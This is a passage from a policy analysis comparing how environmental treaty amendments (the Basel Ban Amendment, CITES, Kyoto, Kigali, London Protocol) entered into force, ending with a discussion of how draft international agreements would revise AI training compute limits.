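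If the EU's law cut exports in 1998, this method would place the fall in the "before" period and find little change when a member state later ratified the amendment. It would therefore underestimate the ban's effect. A fairer test would date the ban from 1998 for all EU members and compare them with rich countries that had no ban, such as Japan and Canada.

The same problem affects a second test in the paper. Kellenberg and Levinson checked whether countries under the ban were sending waste to poorer countries through Annex VII countries that had not accepted the ban, and found no sign of this. But the possible intermediaries included Italy, Ireland and Greece, which also could not lawfully send the waste on to poorer countries.

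Even a correctly dated study might find little effect, because not much recorded trade was left to stop. *Confronting Europe's toxics trade from below*, a history of European campaigns against the trade, reports that by 1992 less than 1% of the hazardous waste produced in the United States and the OECD's European members went to the global South. Public anger, national import bans and the convention's consent rules all preceded the amendment. Official figures also omit illegal trade, which worried the amendment's supporters most. The convention's database has no information on it, according to *The world-wide waste web* (2021), a network study of waste shipments.

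Nobody appears to have isolated the ban's effect since it became law in 2019. Beveridge & Diamond's *Basel Ban Amendment to Restrict International Trade in Hazardous Recyclables* (2019), a law firm's advice to clients, predicted that the effect might be modest because the EU already applied the ban. Other restrictions also came at around the same time. China restricted imports of many recyclable wastes from 2017, Thailand and India followed with their own restrictions, and new Basel controls on plastic waste applied from 2021. *Shift to intra-EU-OECD trade enhanced environmental benefits* compares plastic waste trade among 21 countries in 2019–2020 and 2021–2022, and reports that the share traded among the EU and OECD countries studied rose by 12 percentage points to 71%. The Ban Amendment was meant to shift trade in hazardous waste in the same direction, but the study is about the plastic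 rules, so it isn't evidence that the ban worked.

### The frozen list of countries

The delay had a more definite effect on Annex VII. Some governments outside the annex wanted to join because listed countries can keep receiving hazardous waste from one another. At COP4, in Kuching, Malaysia, in February 1998, the parties considered these requests and agreed in Decision IV/8 to leave the annex unchanged until the amendment entered into force. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *10th Meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP10)* (2011) describes this decision and adds that the parties asked the secretariat to study the issues the annex raised.

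There was a practical case for waiting. Eight parties had accepted the amendment by the end of 1997, all with the original list attached. If the COP had changed the list during ratification, it would have been unclear which version each government had accepted. Supporters of the ban had their own reason to keep the list closed, since they had disliked Liechtenstein's late admission. Nobody in 1998 expected the freeze to last almost twenty-two years.

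Countries that joined the OECD or the EU entered the annex despite the freeze. Puckett had named two applicants in 1997, Israel and Monaco. Israel entered without any decision by the Basel parties when it joined the OECD in 2010. It gained the right to receive waste from countries under the ban, but it does not have to stop its own exports because it has not accepted the amendment. Monaco, which had no such route, accepted the amendment in 2013 and remains outside the annex.

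During the delay, the parties had no way to correct the feature of the ban that critics disliked most, its use of OECD membership as a test. A country that wanted to be judged on its recycling plants, and had no prospect of joining the OECD or the EU, could only wait. Beveridge & Diamond name Singapore, China and Malaysia as places left out of the annex despite their advanced recycling facilities.

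The freeze expired on 5 December 2019, but the parties have not added a country to the annex since, and doing so does not seem to be a priority. The legal work listed in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *15th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Basel Convention* (2026) concerned Annexes I, III and IV, which cover types of waste and methods of treatment.

### Whom the ban binds now

By April 2026, 104 parties had accepted the amendment, but it requires only those in Annex VII to stop exports. Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea are in the annex but are still not bound by the amendment. The United States, which is in the annex as an OECD member, is not bound either.

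| Exporter | Position | Hazardous waste exports to a party outside Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | In Annex VII, has accepted | Prohibited, even if the destination has not accepted |
| Canada | In Annex VII, has not accepted | Possible with the destination's written consent |
| South Africa | Outside Annex VII, has accepted | Possible with the destination's written consent |
| United States | In Annex VII, not a party to the convention | Possible only under a separate agreement |

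Suppose a Canadian firm wants to send used car batteries to a smelter in Indonesia. Indonesia accepted the amendment in 2005 but Canada never did, so the amendment does not stop the shipment, and the original convention's rules on notice and consent apply. Indonesia can still refuse the shipment or prohibit all such imports, and Canada must respect the prohibition.

For waste from these six countries, then, a poorer country's protection depends on its own import rules and its ability to enforce them. Some governments have very strict rules. Malaysia, for example, told the working group in June 2026 that it had banned all imports of electronic waste. A poorer country has a second safeguard against German or French waste, because German or French officials must stop the shipment before it leaves.

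### Was the ban out of date by 2011?

At COP10, Japan complained that the waste trade had changed since 1995. Yang (2020) gives the fullest academic version of this argument in *Trade for the Environment*, using the reports that governments send to the Basel secretariat. About 87% of the recorded trade took place between industrialised countries, whose imports rose from 2.95 million tons in 1998 to 11.8 million in 2011. Imports by newly industrialising countries rose from 1.09 to 1.84 million tons. Yang called the convention's division of countries into two groups outdated, and argued that the convention should encourage capable countries to import waste and help the others build capacity.

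South Africa shows why two groups of countries may be too few. In 2017 it imported 31,658 tons of hazardous waste from seven African countries, about half of it for disposal, and exported 29,883 tons to South Korea, Japan, France and Belgium, nearly all of it metallic waste for recovery. It seems to treat some waste that its neighbours can't handle and to export waste that other countries recycle better. Under the ban, it can't import hazardous waste from Germany, however good its plants are, but it can export its own to a much poorer country that consents.

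These figures are weaker evidence against the ban than they look. If the ban worked, most of the trade would be between rich countries, so the ban could partly explain the 87%. Yang himself thinks the EU's adoption of the ban helped its members to specialise in treating particular wastes. The reports also have large gaps. India and China often left out the amounts they traded, and most of the least developed countries cannot inspect what crosses their borders.

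Waste trade from rich to poorer countries remained substantial, at least by Kellenberg and Levinson's broad measure. It totaled 456 million tons from 1988 to 2008, compared with 211 million tons among countries outside Annex VII. Much of this was scrap that the ban does not cover, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that the ban targeted a trade that no longer mattered. The growth of trade among developing countries shows that the ban was incomplete, which is a reason to add rules for that trade rather than drop the rule for rich exporters.

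The argument from better recycling is harder to answer, because the ban is based on the belief that shipments to poorer countries are too risky as a class. Some plants were always exceptions, and by 2011 there were more of them. Lawyers who advise industry still make this argument. *The Circular Economy Runs Through Basel* (Hagen, LaMotte and Meng, 2021) calls for revising the convention to suit a growing trade in recyclable materials. Lucier and Gareau criticize this kind of language in *From Waste to Resources?* They argue that industry helped shape newer rules that speed the flow of toxic material to less developed countries, and that calling the waste a resource makes this look legitimate.

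Supporters can also cite Setiawan (2022), who argues in the doctoral thesis *The Basel Convention as an Evolving Treaty Regime* that a ban based on groups of countries leaves less room for error or misconduct than judging each shipment separately. Setiawan also expects the amendment's statement about high risk to make the convention's general standard, "environmentally sound management", stricter over time. A stricter standard might eventually affect countries that never accepted the ban, but this is still a prediction, and those countries have good grounds to resist the change.

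The clearest legal gain from the amendment's entry into force was in countries that already had the ban in their own law. Before December 2019, when it took effect, the EU could have repealed its export ban by ordinary legislation without breaching an amendment in force. A repeal would now breach a treaty obligation to every other party that has accepted the amendment. The gain is modest because the EU showed little sign of wanting to repeal the ban.

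Neither the treaty nor EU law does much to stop exporters who ignore it. In 2006, twelve years after the EU stopped waste exports to Africa, a ship from Amsterdam unloaded toxic waste in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. A local contractor disposed of it improperly, and Yang reports 17 deaths and more than 30,000 injuries as a result.

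## How have amendments to other treaties and annexes fared?

In May 2019, seven months before the Ban Amendment entered into force, the parties to the Basel Convention adopted tighter controls on plastic waste. The new rules took legal effect for almost every party within a year because the parties put them in the annexes rather than the main text. Amendments to other treaties have varied just as widely in how long they took. One took thirty years to enter into force, another took a little over two, and a third, adopted in 2009, is still not in force.

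### Plastic and electronic waste in the Basel annexes

The plastic changes went through the opt-out procedure in Article 18, under which an annex change binds every party that does not object within six months. The depositary circulated the text on 24 September 2019, and Canada, China and Turkey replied that they could not accept it. The changes became effective for all other parties on 24 March 2020, according to the UN notice in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX to the Convention*. The new entries applied only from 1 January 2021, as the Basel Convention secretariat explains, so governments and waste firms had nine more months to prepare.

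The changes on electronic waste took longer. The parties adopted them in June 2022 to bring all electrical and electronic waste under the convention's system of notice and consent, according to the Basel Convention's *E-waste Amendments*. But the depositary did not circulate the text until 1 July 2024, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2025. The United Nations' *Entry into force of amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX* (2025) lists Canada, Israel and New Zealand as the parties that objected in time.

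Some objections are temporary. Canada had trouble accepting the plastic changes because it sends waste to the United States, which is outside the convention, and needed a separate agreement to continue. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a Canadian official said that the OECD had failed to find a solution for all its members, so Canada negotiated its own arrangement with the United States. Canada accepted the changes on 29 December 2020, three days before the new controls applied. By March 2021, only Turkey had not accepted them, according to a speech in the Canadian House of Commons, also on openparliament.ca.

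Part of this speed comes from the rule, since a ministry that never replies no longer delays anything. But the annex changes required much less than the Ban Amendment did. They added kinds of waste to a consent system that every party already had to run. A Japanese firm can still ship mixed plastic waste to Malaysia if the Malaysian government agrees, whereas the Ban Amendment would forbid Japan to allow a shipment of hazardous waste even with Malaysia's agreement. Governments are likely to object less to extra paperwork than to losing a trade.

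The good record of opt-out procedures is weak evidence of how they would work for proposals as contentious as the Ban Amendment, because such proposals seldom go through them. Most treaties with an opt-out confine it to their annexes, as the Basel Convention does. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) classified 491 amendment procedures in environmental treaties. In 74 of them, a change binds the parties that do not object, and 69 of those 74 apply only to annexes.

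If the Ban Amendment had gone through Article 18's opt-out procedure in 1995, it could have bound Germany and the other willing exporting countries within about a year instead of in 2019. Canada and Japan could have stayed out by sending the depositary a letter, leaving their exporters as free as they are now. The opt-out would therefore have removed the delay without binding any country determined to stay out. But those governments would have had to object openly, and some of the less determined might have let the deadline pass and been bound.

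The Minamata Convention, a 2013 treaty on mercury, has a similar procedure with a longer wait, giving parties a full year to object. In 2022 its parties added eight products to the list of mercury products that nobody may make or trade after 2025, and the change entered into force on 28 September 2023, according to the Minamata Convention's *Adopted amendments to annexes A and B*. For the latest changes, the secretariat counts the year for objections from the depositary's notice of 23 March 2026 (Minamata Convention, 2026). A state can also declare in advance that annex changes will bind it only if it accepts them, which replaces the opt-out with ratification for that state. China objected to an earlier set of changes that the depositary circulated in April 2024 but withdrew its objection in March 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*.

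Under the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, the exceptions have lasted longer. The original list had twelve substances, and Bélanger and Morin report that of twenty added later, China had accepted eleven, India eight and Australia none. A quick procedure, like slow ratification, can leave members of the same treaty bound by different rules.

### Thirty years for the Gaborone amendment

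The slowest case is an amendment to CITES, the 1973 convention on international trade in endangered species. The amendment lets regional organisations of states join the convention, and the obvious candidate was the European Community. The parties adopted it in Gaborone, Botswana, on 30 April 1983, and it entered into force on 29 November 2013.

Uncertainty about the count can't explain this delay, because the parties had decided in 1983 that the amendment needed acceptance from two-thirds of the 80 states then party to the convention, or 54. CITES's *Entry into force of the amendment to Article XXI* (2013) dates the first acceptance, from Monaco, to August 1983 and the fifty-fourth, from Costa Rica, to September 2013. By then, 43 states that had joined since 1983 had also accepted, but their acceptances did not count toward the 54.

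Acceptances followed a pattern much like that of the Ban Amendment. The countries with the most to gain accepted first, and every EU member among the original parties had accepted by the end of 1993. The last 22 acceptances came from countries outside the EU, such as Ghana, Peru and Nicaragua, for which the amendment changed almost nothing. After Switzerland accepted in November 1994, no other original party did so for more than four years.

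Other rules would have given very different dates for the same acceptances:

- If the parties had needed 54 acceptances from any members, Venezuela's would have met the requirement in June 1999, and the amendment would have entered into force that August.
- If more than half of the original parties had been enough, Niger's would have met it in June 2002.
- Under the current-time approach, the amendment would have needed 119 acceptances in September 2013, when it had 97.

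The fixed base therefore helped, since the amendment would otherwise still have been 22 acceptances short in its thirty-first year. But reaching even a simple majority of the original parties would have taken nineteen years, so most of the delay happened because too few governments cared about the amendment, not because the threshold was two-thirds.

An earlier amendment to the same convention supports this explanation. The parties adopted it in Bonn in June 1979 to deal with the convention's finances, and according to CITES it entered into force less than eight years later, in April 1987, under the same two-thirds clause. Every party had some interest in how the convention was funded, while only a few had an interest in letting the European Community join.

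### How other parties fixed the base

The amendment clause of CITES, as printed in Lexmea's *CITES Convention*, requires acceptance by "two-thirds of the Parties" but doesn't specify the date for counting them. The parties addressed this at their fourth regular meeting, in Gaborone in April 1983. In CITES's *Interpretation of Article XVII, paragraph 3, of the Convention* (Resolution Conf. 4.27), they acknowledged that both a narrow and a wide reading were legally defensible. They chose the narrow one, two-thirds of the parties at the time the amendment was adopted, and noted that no amendment could enter into force until the required number was established.

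The parties only "recommended" this reading, a weaker word than the Basel parties used in 2011, but that was enough for Switzerland, the depositary for CITES, to adopt it. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Entry into force of the Amendment to Article XXI of the CITES* (2013) treats Costa Rica's acceptance as the one that completed the required number. Switzerland was already the depositary of a treaty that used the fixed-time approach when it helped to broker that approach for the Basel Convention.

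The Ramsar Convention, which protects wetlands, also required two-thirds of its parties to accept an amendment, but did not specify the date for counting them. Its parties adopted amendments under this clause in 1987. In *Resolution 4.1* (1990), they decided that the clause meant two-thirds of the parties at the time of adoption. According to a note under the text, the resolution follows the CITES one.

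The Basel parties thus had two precedents more than twenty years old, but their question was harder because the CITES and Ramsar clauses contain nothing like the puzzling words "who accepted them". They also addressed it much later. The CITES parties settled how to count acceptances in the month they adopted the Gaborone amendment, before any government could work out which answer would help its side. By the time the Basel parties asked, everyone could see that one approach would bring the Ban Amendment into force much sooner than the other.

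More recent treaties specify the date for counting the parties whose ratification an amendment needs. The Minamata Convention requires ratification by three-fourths of the "Parties that were Parties at the time" of adoption, according to the English text published by Turkey's environment ministry. The 2023 agreement on marine life in the high seas requires two-thirds of the parties at the time of adoption. Such a clause would have prevented the Basel parties' dispute over which date to use.

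### The Doha and Kigali amendments

Fixing the base at the date of adoption makes no difference if the number of parties stays the same. The Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries, requires three-fourths of its parties to accept an amendment but gives no date for counting the parties. Its parties adopted the Doha Amendment, which set new limits for 2013 to 2020, on 8 December 2012. Canada left the protocol a week later and Afghanistan joined the following year, so the number of member states stayed at 191. The amendment therefore needed 144 acceptances whether the base was the membership at adoption or the current membership, and the UN's climate secretariat, UNFCCC, announced that number. The secretariat did not count the EU's acceptance, and neither did the depositary for the Ban Amendment.

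The Doha Amendment was unusual because any delay used up part of the period it governed, which began three weeks after its adoption and lasted eight years. In September 2020 it still needed more acceptances, and Bolivia, Angola and Ghana deposited theirs within a week. Jamaica followed on 1 October and Nigeria on 2 October. Nigeria's was the 144th and the last one needed, and it came hours before the deadline for the amendment to take effect within its period, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). An amendment to the protocol takes effect ninety days after the last acceptance it needs, so the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020) gives its date of entry into force as 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

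Entry into force still had some use. IISD (2020), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, quotes the UN's climate secretariat as saying that accounting for the period could go ahead and the compliance committee could carry out its legal functions. The committee could check whether governments had kept within their limits. But almost all the period's emissions had already happened, so the treaty obligation could no longer influence them. Governments that had cut emissions in the meantime had done so under their own laws or political promises, much as the EU applied its waste export ban before 2019.

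None of the last five countries to accept the amendment had an emission limit under it, so here too, entry into force depended on countries that the new rule hardly affected.

On 15 October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer adopted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are refrigerants and powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment had its own entry-into-force clause, quoted in Open Climate Data's *Kigali Amendment*. It would enter into force on 1 January 2019 if at least twenty parties had accepted it by then, and otherwise ninety days after the twentieth acceptance. The protocol has nearly 200 parties, so about a tenth of them were enough.

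The Kigali Amendment received its twentieth acceptance on 17 November 2017, thirteen months after adoption, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017). Its starting date was more than a year later, in the same year that developed countries were to begin reducing HFCs. By then 65 countries had ratified it, according to UNEP's *Kigali Amendment implementation begins* (2019). That is about a third of the membership, so a three-fourths threshold would have kept the amendment out of force in the year the first reductions were due.

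Governments were also unusually keen on the Kigali Amendment. The Ban Amendment had only eight acceptances at a comparable age, and even with a threshold of twenty it would not have entered into force until May 2000. The same threshold would have brought the Gaborone amendment into force in September 1988, more than five years after its adoption, and the Doha Amendment in early 2015, about as soon after adoption as the Kigali Amendment. That would have saved years in each case, but the Kigali Amendment had twenty acceptances after thirteen months, while the Doha Amendment took almost two years to collect as many.

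When the threshold is low, the countries that go first take on costs while competitors stay out. The parties could accept that risk in Kigali partly because no government had to join before it was ready. They were more cautious about Article 4 of the protocol, which restricts trade with outsiders, and set a separate entry condition for changes to it. A trade restriction affects countries that have not accepted it, so there is more reason to ask for wide support first.

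### The London Protocol and provisional application

Governments that can't wait for an amendment to enter into force may agree to apply it provisionally. A recent example comes from the London Protocol of 1996, which forbids dumping waste at sea, including storing it under the seabed, unless the waste is on a permitted list in Annex 1. When governments became interested in capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and burying it offshore, they found that they had already prohibited this, mostly unintentionally. *Provisional Application of an Amendment to the London Protocol* (Bankes, 2019), a legal commentary, traces how they dealt with the problem.

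The parties needed two changes, and the protocol required a different procedure for each. In 2006 they added carbon dioxide to the list in Annex 1. Annex changes bind every party that does not object within 100 days, and none objected, so each party could store its own carbon dioxide under its own seabed. But Article 6 still prohibited exporting waste for dumping in another country's waters. On 30 October 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to exempt carbon dioxide if the two countries involved had agreed how to divide responsibility for permits. Because this amendment changed the protocol's main text, two-thirds of the parties had to accept it. Ten years later, six of the 53 parties had accepted it.

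These two changes are a better test of the opt-out rule than the Basel cases, since they belong to one treaty and served the same purpose. The annex change took effect within 100 days, while the other has not taken effect in seventeen years. The subject may still explain some of the difference, because most parties had no plans to export carbon dioxide. But their lack of interest would have let the amendment through under an opt-out procedure, whereas under Article 21 it has kept the amendment from entering into force.

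The membership has also grown, from 37 parties in 2009 to the 56 that the Zero Emissions Platform's *From barrier to enabler* counts today. That raises the two-thirds threshold from 25 acceptances to 38. The platform, a European body that advises on carbon storage, gives 24 and 37, but both fall just short of two-thirds. The amendment has sixteen acceptances, too few to be in force under either approach.

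#### How the 2019 resolution works

In 2019 Norway and the Netherlands proposed letting willing countries apply the amendment at once. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows such provisional application if the treaty provides for it or if "the negotiating States have in some other manner so agreed". Neither the protocol nor the amendment mentioned provisional application, so the parties had to agree on it separately, which they did by consensus on 11 October 2019.

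A country that wants to use the arrangement must give the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the protocol's depositary, a declaration that it will apply the amendment provisionally. It must also make an agreement with the country at the other end of the shipment and then notify the IMO of that agreement. It does not have to accept the amendment, though nearly all the countries that use the arrangement have accepted it.

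The consensus mattered because this amendment relaxes a prohibition. Until it enters into force, Article 6 forbids Belgium, for example, from sending carbon dioxide to Norway. Belgium owes that duty to all the other parties, so an agreement with Norway alone could not release it. The parties therefore agreed, in effect, not to complain. Their resolution, which Germany's environment ministry has reprinted, declares that such an export "will not be in breach of article 6".

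An amendment that tightens a rule does not create this problem. A country may follow the stricter rule on its own without breaking the older one, as the EU did with its ban on waste exports from 1998. But it can't secure the same restraint from others by acting alone. Provisional application could help by turning separate policies into a shared obligation, but only among countries that declare it, and each could still end it by giving notice.

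Bankes points to a possible weakness in the legal basis. Article 25 refers to "negotiating States", and it is not clear whether this includes states that join a treaty later. The proposal assumed that it meant all the parties to the protocol. Bankes thinks this assumption may be too hasty but hardly matters, since all the parties agreed. He also notes that the arrangement works even if only some parties use it, because every export needs the consent of both countries concerned. Many other amendments would not work this way.

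Some parties had wanted to limit the arrangement to emissions that a country could not otherwise prevent. The drafting group rejected this wording, which might have left companies unable to prove that their projects qualified. The resolution also states that it "does not set any precedent" for using provisional application elsewhere under the protocol. As with the Basel parties' decision of 2011, the governments agreed on a way to resolve one deadlock and tried to prevent its use in other cases.

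#### Where the amendment stands

By August 2026 sixteen parties had accepted the export amendment, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*. Japan was the most recent, in December 2025. All except Croatia, Estonia and Iran apply it provisionally. Germany's parliament approved the amendment in March 2026, but even with Germany, the total would be less than half the number the protocol requires.

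The arrangement has still allowed exports. By late 2025 governments had notified the IMO of eleven agreements, seven of them between Norway and another country. Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, reports that Norway's Northern Lights storage project is operating and credits the 2019 resolution with making it possible. Dixon works for IEAGHG, a carbon capture research programme, and so has an interest in the technology, but Article 6 would plainly have forbidden the shipments from abroad without the resolution.

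Provisional application has not slowed ratification so far, even though countries that already have what they want might see no reason to accept. Six parties accepted in the ten years before the resolution and ten in the six years after it. Nine of those ten also apply the amendment provisionally, so countries with a practical use for it seem to complete both steps together. Parties with no use for it have not accepted, and the amendment can't reach two-thirds without many of them.

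Another amendment to the London Protocol, adopted in 2013, has fared worse. It would prohibit marine geoengineering projects except for research. Marine geoengineering means deliberately altering the sea to counteract climate change, for instance by fertilising it so that algae take up carbon. Only nine parties had accepted the amendment by late 2025, three more than the year before. According to IEAGHG's *50 years of the London Convention*, a legal working group was considering in 2023 whether it would be feasible to apply this amendment provisionally too.

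The amendment covers only ocean fertilisation, but since it was adopted private firms have begun projects with other methods, such as making seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. The parties want to add these methods, but Dixon reports a continuing debate over whether they can amend an amendment that is not yet in force. The Basel parties avoided this problem by freezing the list of countries in Annex VII, though the list risked being out of date by the time the Ban Amendment entered into force.

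### How typical are these delays?

Nobody seems to have measured how long treaty amendments usually take. The broadest survey, by Bélanger and Morin, covers the rules for amending treaties rather than the delays. They read 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, found amendment provisions in 335, and recorded what share of the parties had to adopt a change, what share had to accept it, and whom it would bind.

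In the most common design, used in 127 of the 491 procedures, the parties adopt an amendment by a special majority, a special majority must then bring it into force, and no party has to follow it against its will. The Ban Amendment and the CITES, Kyoto and London amendments in this section all went through this type of procedure. Only sixteen procedures could bind a party that objected and did not leave the treaty. Bélanger and Morin also found that treaties between states of very unequal wealth were less likely to have amendment provisions, and that any they had protected each state's consent more strongly. They infer that powerful states don't like to sign agreements that others could change without them.

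Treaties with amendment provisions had changed 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those without them. The provisions probably helped, but the comparison does not isolate their effect, because treaties that have them also tend to have more members, which makes informal renegotiation harder.

Without a survey of delays, the cases here can't show how long amendments typically take. Several are well known because they went badly, and all of them concern the environment. A less famous amendment, to a European protocol on air pollution, needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. It was adopted in May 2012 and entered into force in October 2019, according to the United Nations' *Amendment of the text and annexes II to IX to the Protocol*. Among the amendments below that needed two-thirds or more and have entered into force, the shortest wait was seven years.

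| Change and year of adoption | Share required | Base of the count | Time to entry into force | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITES, Bonn (1979) | Two-thirds | Parties at adoption, by resolution | 7.8 years | Parties that accept |
| CITES, Gaborone (1983) | Two-thirds | Parties at adoption, by resolution | 30.6 years | Parties that accept, and states that joined after its entry into force |
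| Basel Ban Amendment (1995) | Three-fourths | Parties at adoption, by the 2011 decision | 24.2 years | Parties that accept |
| London Protocol, carbon dioxide exports (2009) | Two-thirds | Parties, no date given | Not in force after 17 years | Parties that accept; 13 apply it provisionally |
| European air pollution protocol (2012) | Two-thirds | Parties, no date given | 7.4 years | Parties that accept |
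| Kyoto Protocol, Doha (2012) | Three-fourths | Parties, no date given | 8.1 years | Parties that accept |
| London Protocol, geoengineering (2013) | Two-thirds | Parties, no date given | Not in force after 13 years | Parties that accept |
| Montreal Protocol, Kigali (2016) | Twenty acceptances | None | 2.2 years | Parties that accept |
| London Protocol, carbon dioxide storage, annex (2006) | None | None | 100 days at most | Parties that do not object |
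| Basel Convention, plastic waste, annexes (2019) | None | None | 0.9 years, with new controls after 1.6 | Parties that do not object |
| Basel Convention, electronic waste, annexes (2022) | None | None | 2.5 years | Parties that do not object |

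## What do draft AI agreements say about changing a training limit?

As of December 2026, international limits on AI training exist only in proposals by researchers and campaigners, few of which include a full treaty text. Under the most detailed draft, the United States and China could set a new limit for every other party without anyone having to ratify it. An older draft gives that power to an agency that the parties would still have to create. Governments have signed a Council of Europe convention on AI, but it contains no training limit, and its amendment rule is far stricter because every party must accept a change.

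### The diplomatic position

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop the framework within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable ones, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

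A training limit could become one of those baselines, but Guterres did not ask for one, and he leaves office at the end of December. GDN Online reported that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July, was not meant to produce a treaty.

France launched a separate declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, as published by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call was too weak. Two weeks later President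 Macron counted 18 heads of state and government among the signatories. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a training limit, did not sign at the launch.

### Why drafters expect to revise the number

A training limit caps the number of arithmetic steps, counted as floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer may use to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than people. They write that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the computation in advance, and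 inspectors can check it because the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips.

More computation usually produces a more capable model, but this is an observed pattern and could change. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of earlier proposals, describes attempts to add other measures to the computation limit, each of which has its own difficulty. The number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) tends to rise with computation and is harder to monitor. There is no standard measure of training data quality, and a limit on expected abilities would still depend on predicting what a model can do, which is difficult.

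The proxy also weakens over time because of algorithmic progress: better methods let developers train a model of given ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from a March 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given score at predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. This is equivalent to a yearly factor of about 2.8, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

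DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, then after one year of such progress a developer could train a model of that standard under an unchanged limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The estimate is a rough guide to the coming years because its data stop in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and skill at predicting text is only one measure of ability. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the computing power needed, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. Scher and colleagues want to ban research into better training methods as well as large training runs. The research ban should slow the decline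 if governments could enforce it, though Scher and colleagues still expect some progress.

### The drafts disagree about where to start

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four set a ceiling above which training would be illegal. The other four deal mainly with verification and do not specify a ceiling.

| Proposal | Ceiling on training, in FLOP | Licensing or monitoring begins at |
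|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25 | No figure given |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, a gap equal to about six years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. Andrea Miotti's proposals span the whole range, since his 2023 draft treaty had a ceiling of 10^24. Part of the difference comes from design, because a plan that requires licences from 10^25 can set its outright ban higher. But even people who favour a ceiling disagree widely about its level, so governments could expect an argument whenever they tried to revise it.

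They could not lower the number indefinitely, because smaller training sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, so satellites can usually detect it. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The figure of 10,000 rests on one study using public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

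A lower training limit may also require changes to other rules. Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. By their calculation, such a cluster takes about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so it is too slow to be much use for a prohibited run. If the limit fell to 10^23, the same cluster could reach it in about ten weeks, so the parties would probably have to reduce the permitted cluster size.

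### National rules leave revision to officials

Governments have already written computation thresholds into national and EU rules, and they did not expect legislators to vote on every revision. Scholefield and colleagues give three examples:

- The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and involves the EU's AI Office in revising that figure.
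- President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP and let the Secretary of Commerce change the number.
- California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would initially have covered models above 10^26 FLOP and given revision to a state agency.

Crossing any of these thresholds brings extra duties, such as reporting, but doesn't make the training illegal, so legislators had less at stake in delegating control of the thresholds than governments would have in delegating control of a ban. The examples also come from single jurisdictions, where an official can act under powers that a legislature or president has already granted, whereas between states the treaty itself has to grant the power.

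The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revising computation thresholds as often as every couple of months.

### A yearly review without a rule for adopting the result

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains one of the first complete drafts. The draft would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Article III describes both numbers as imperfect proxies "that will be updated over time" and states that dangerous systems will need less computation as methods improve. The parties would meet in Geneva a year after the treaty entered into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the ceiling.

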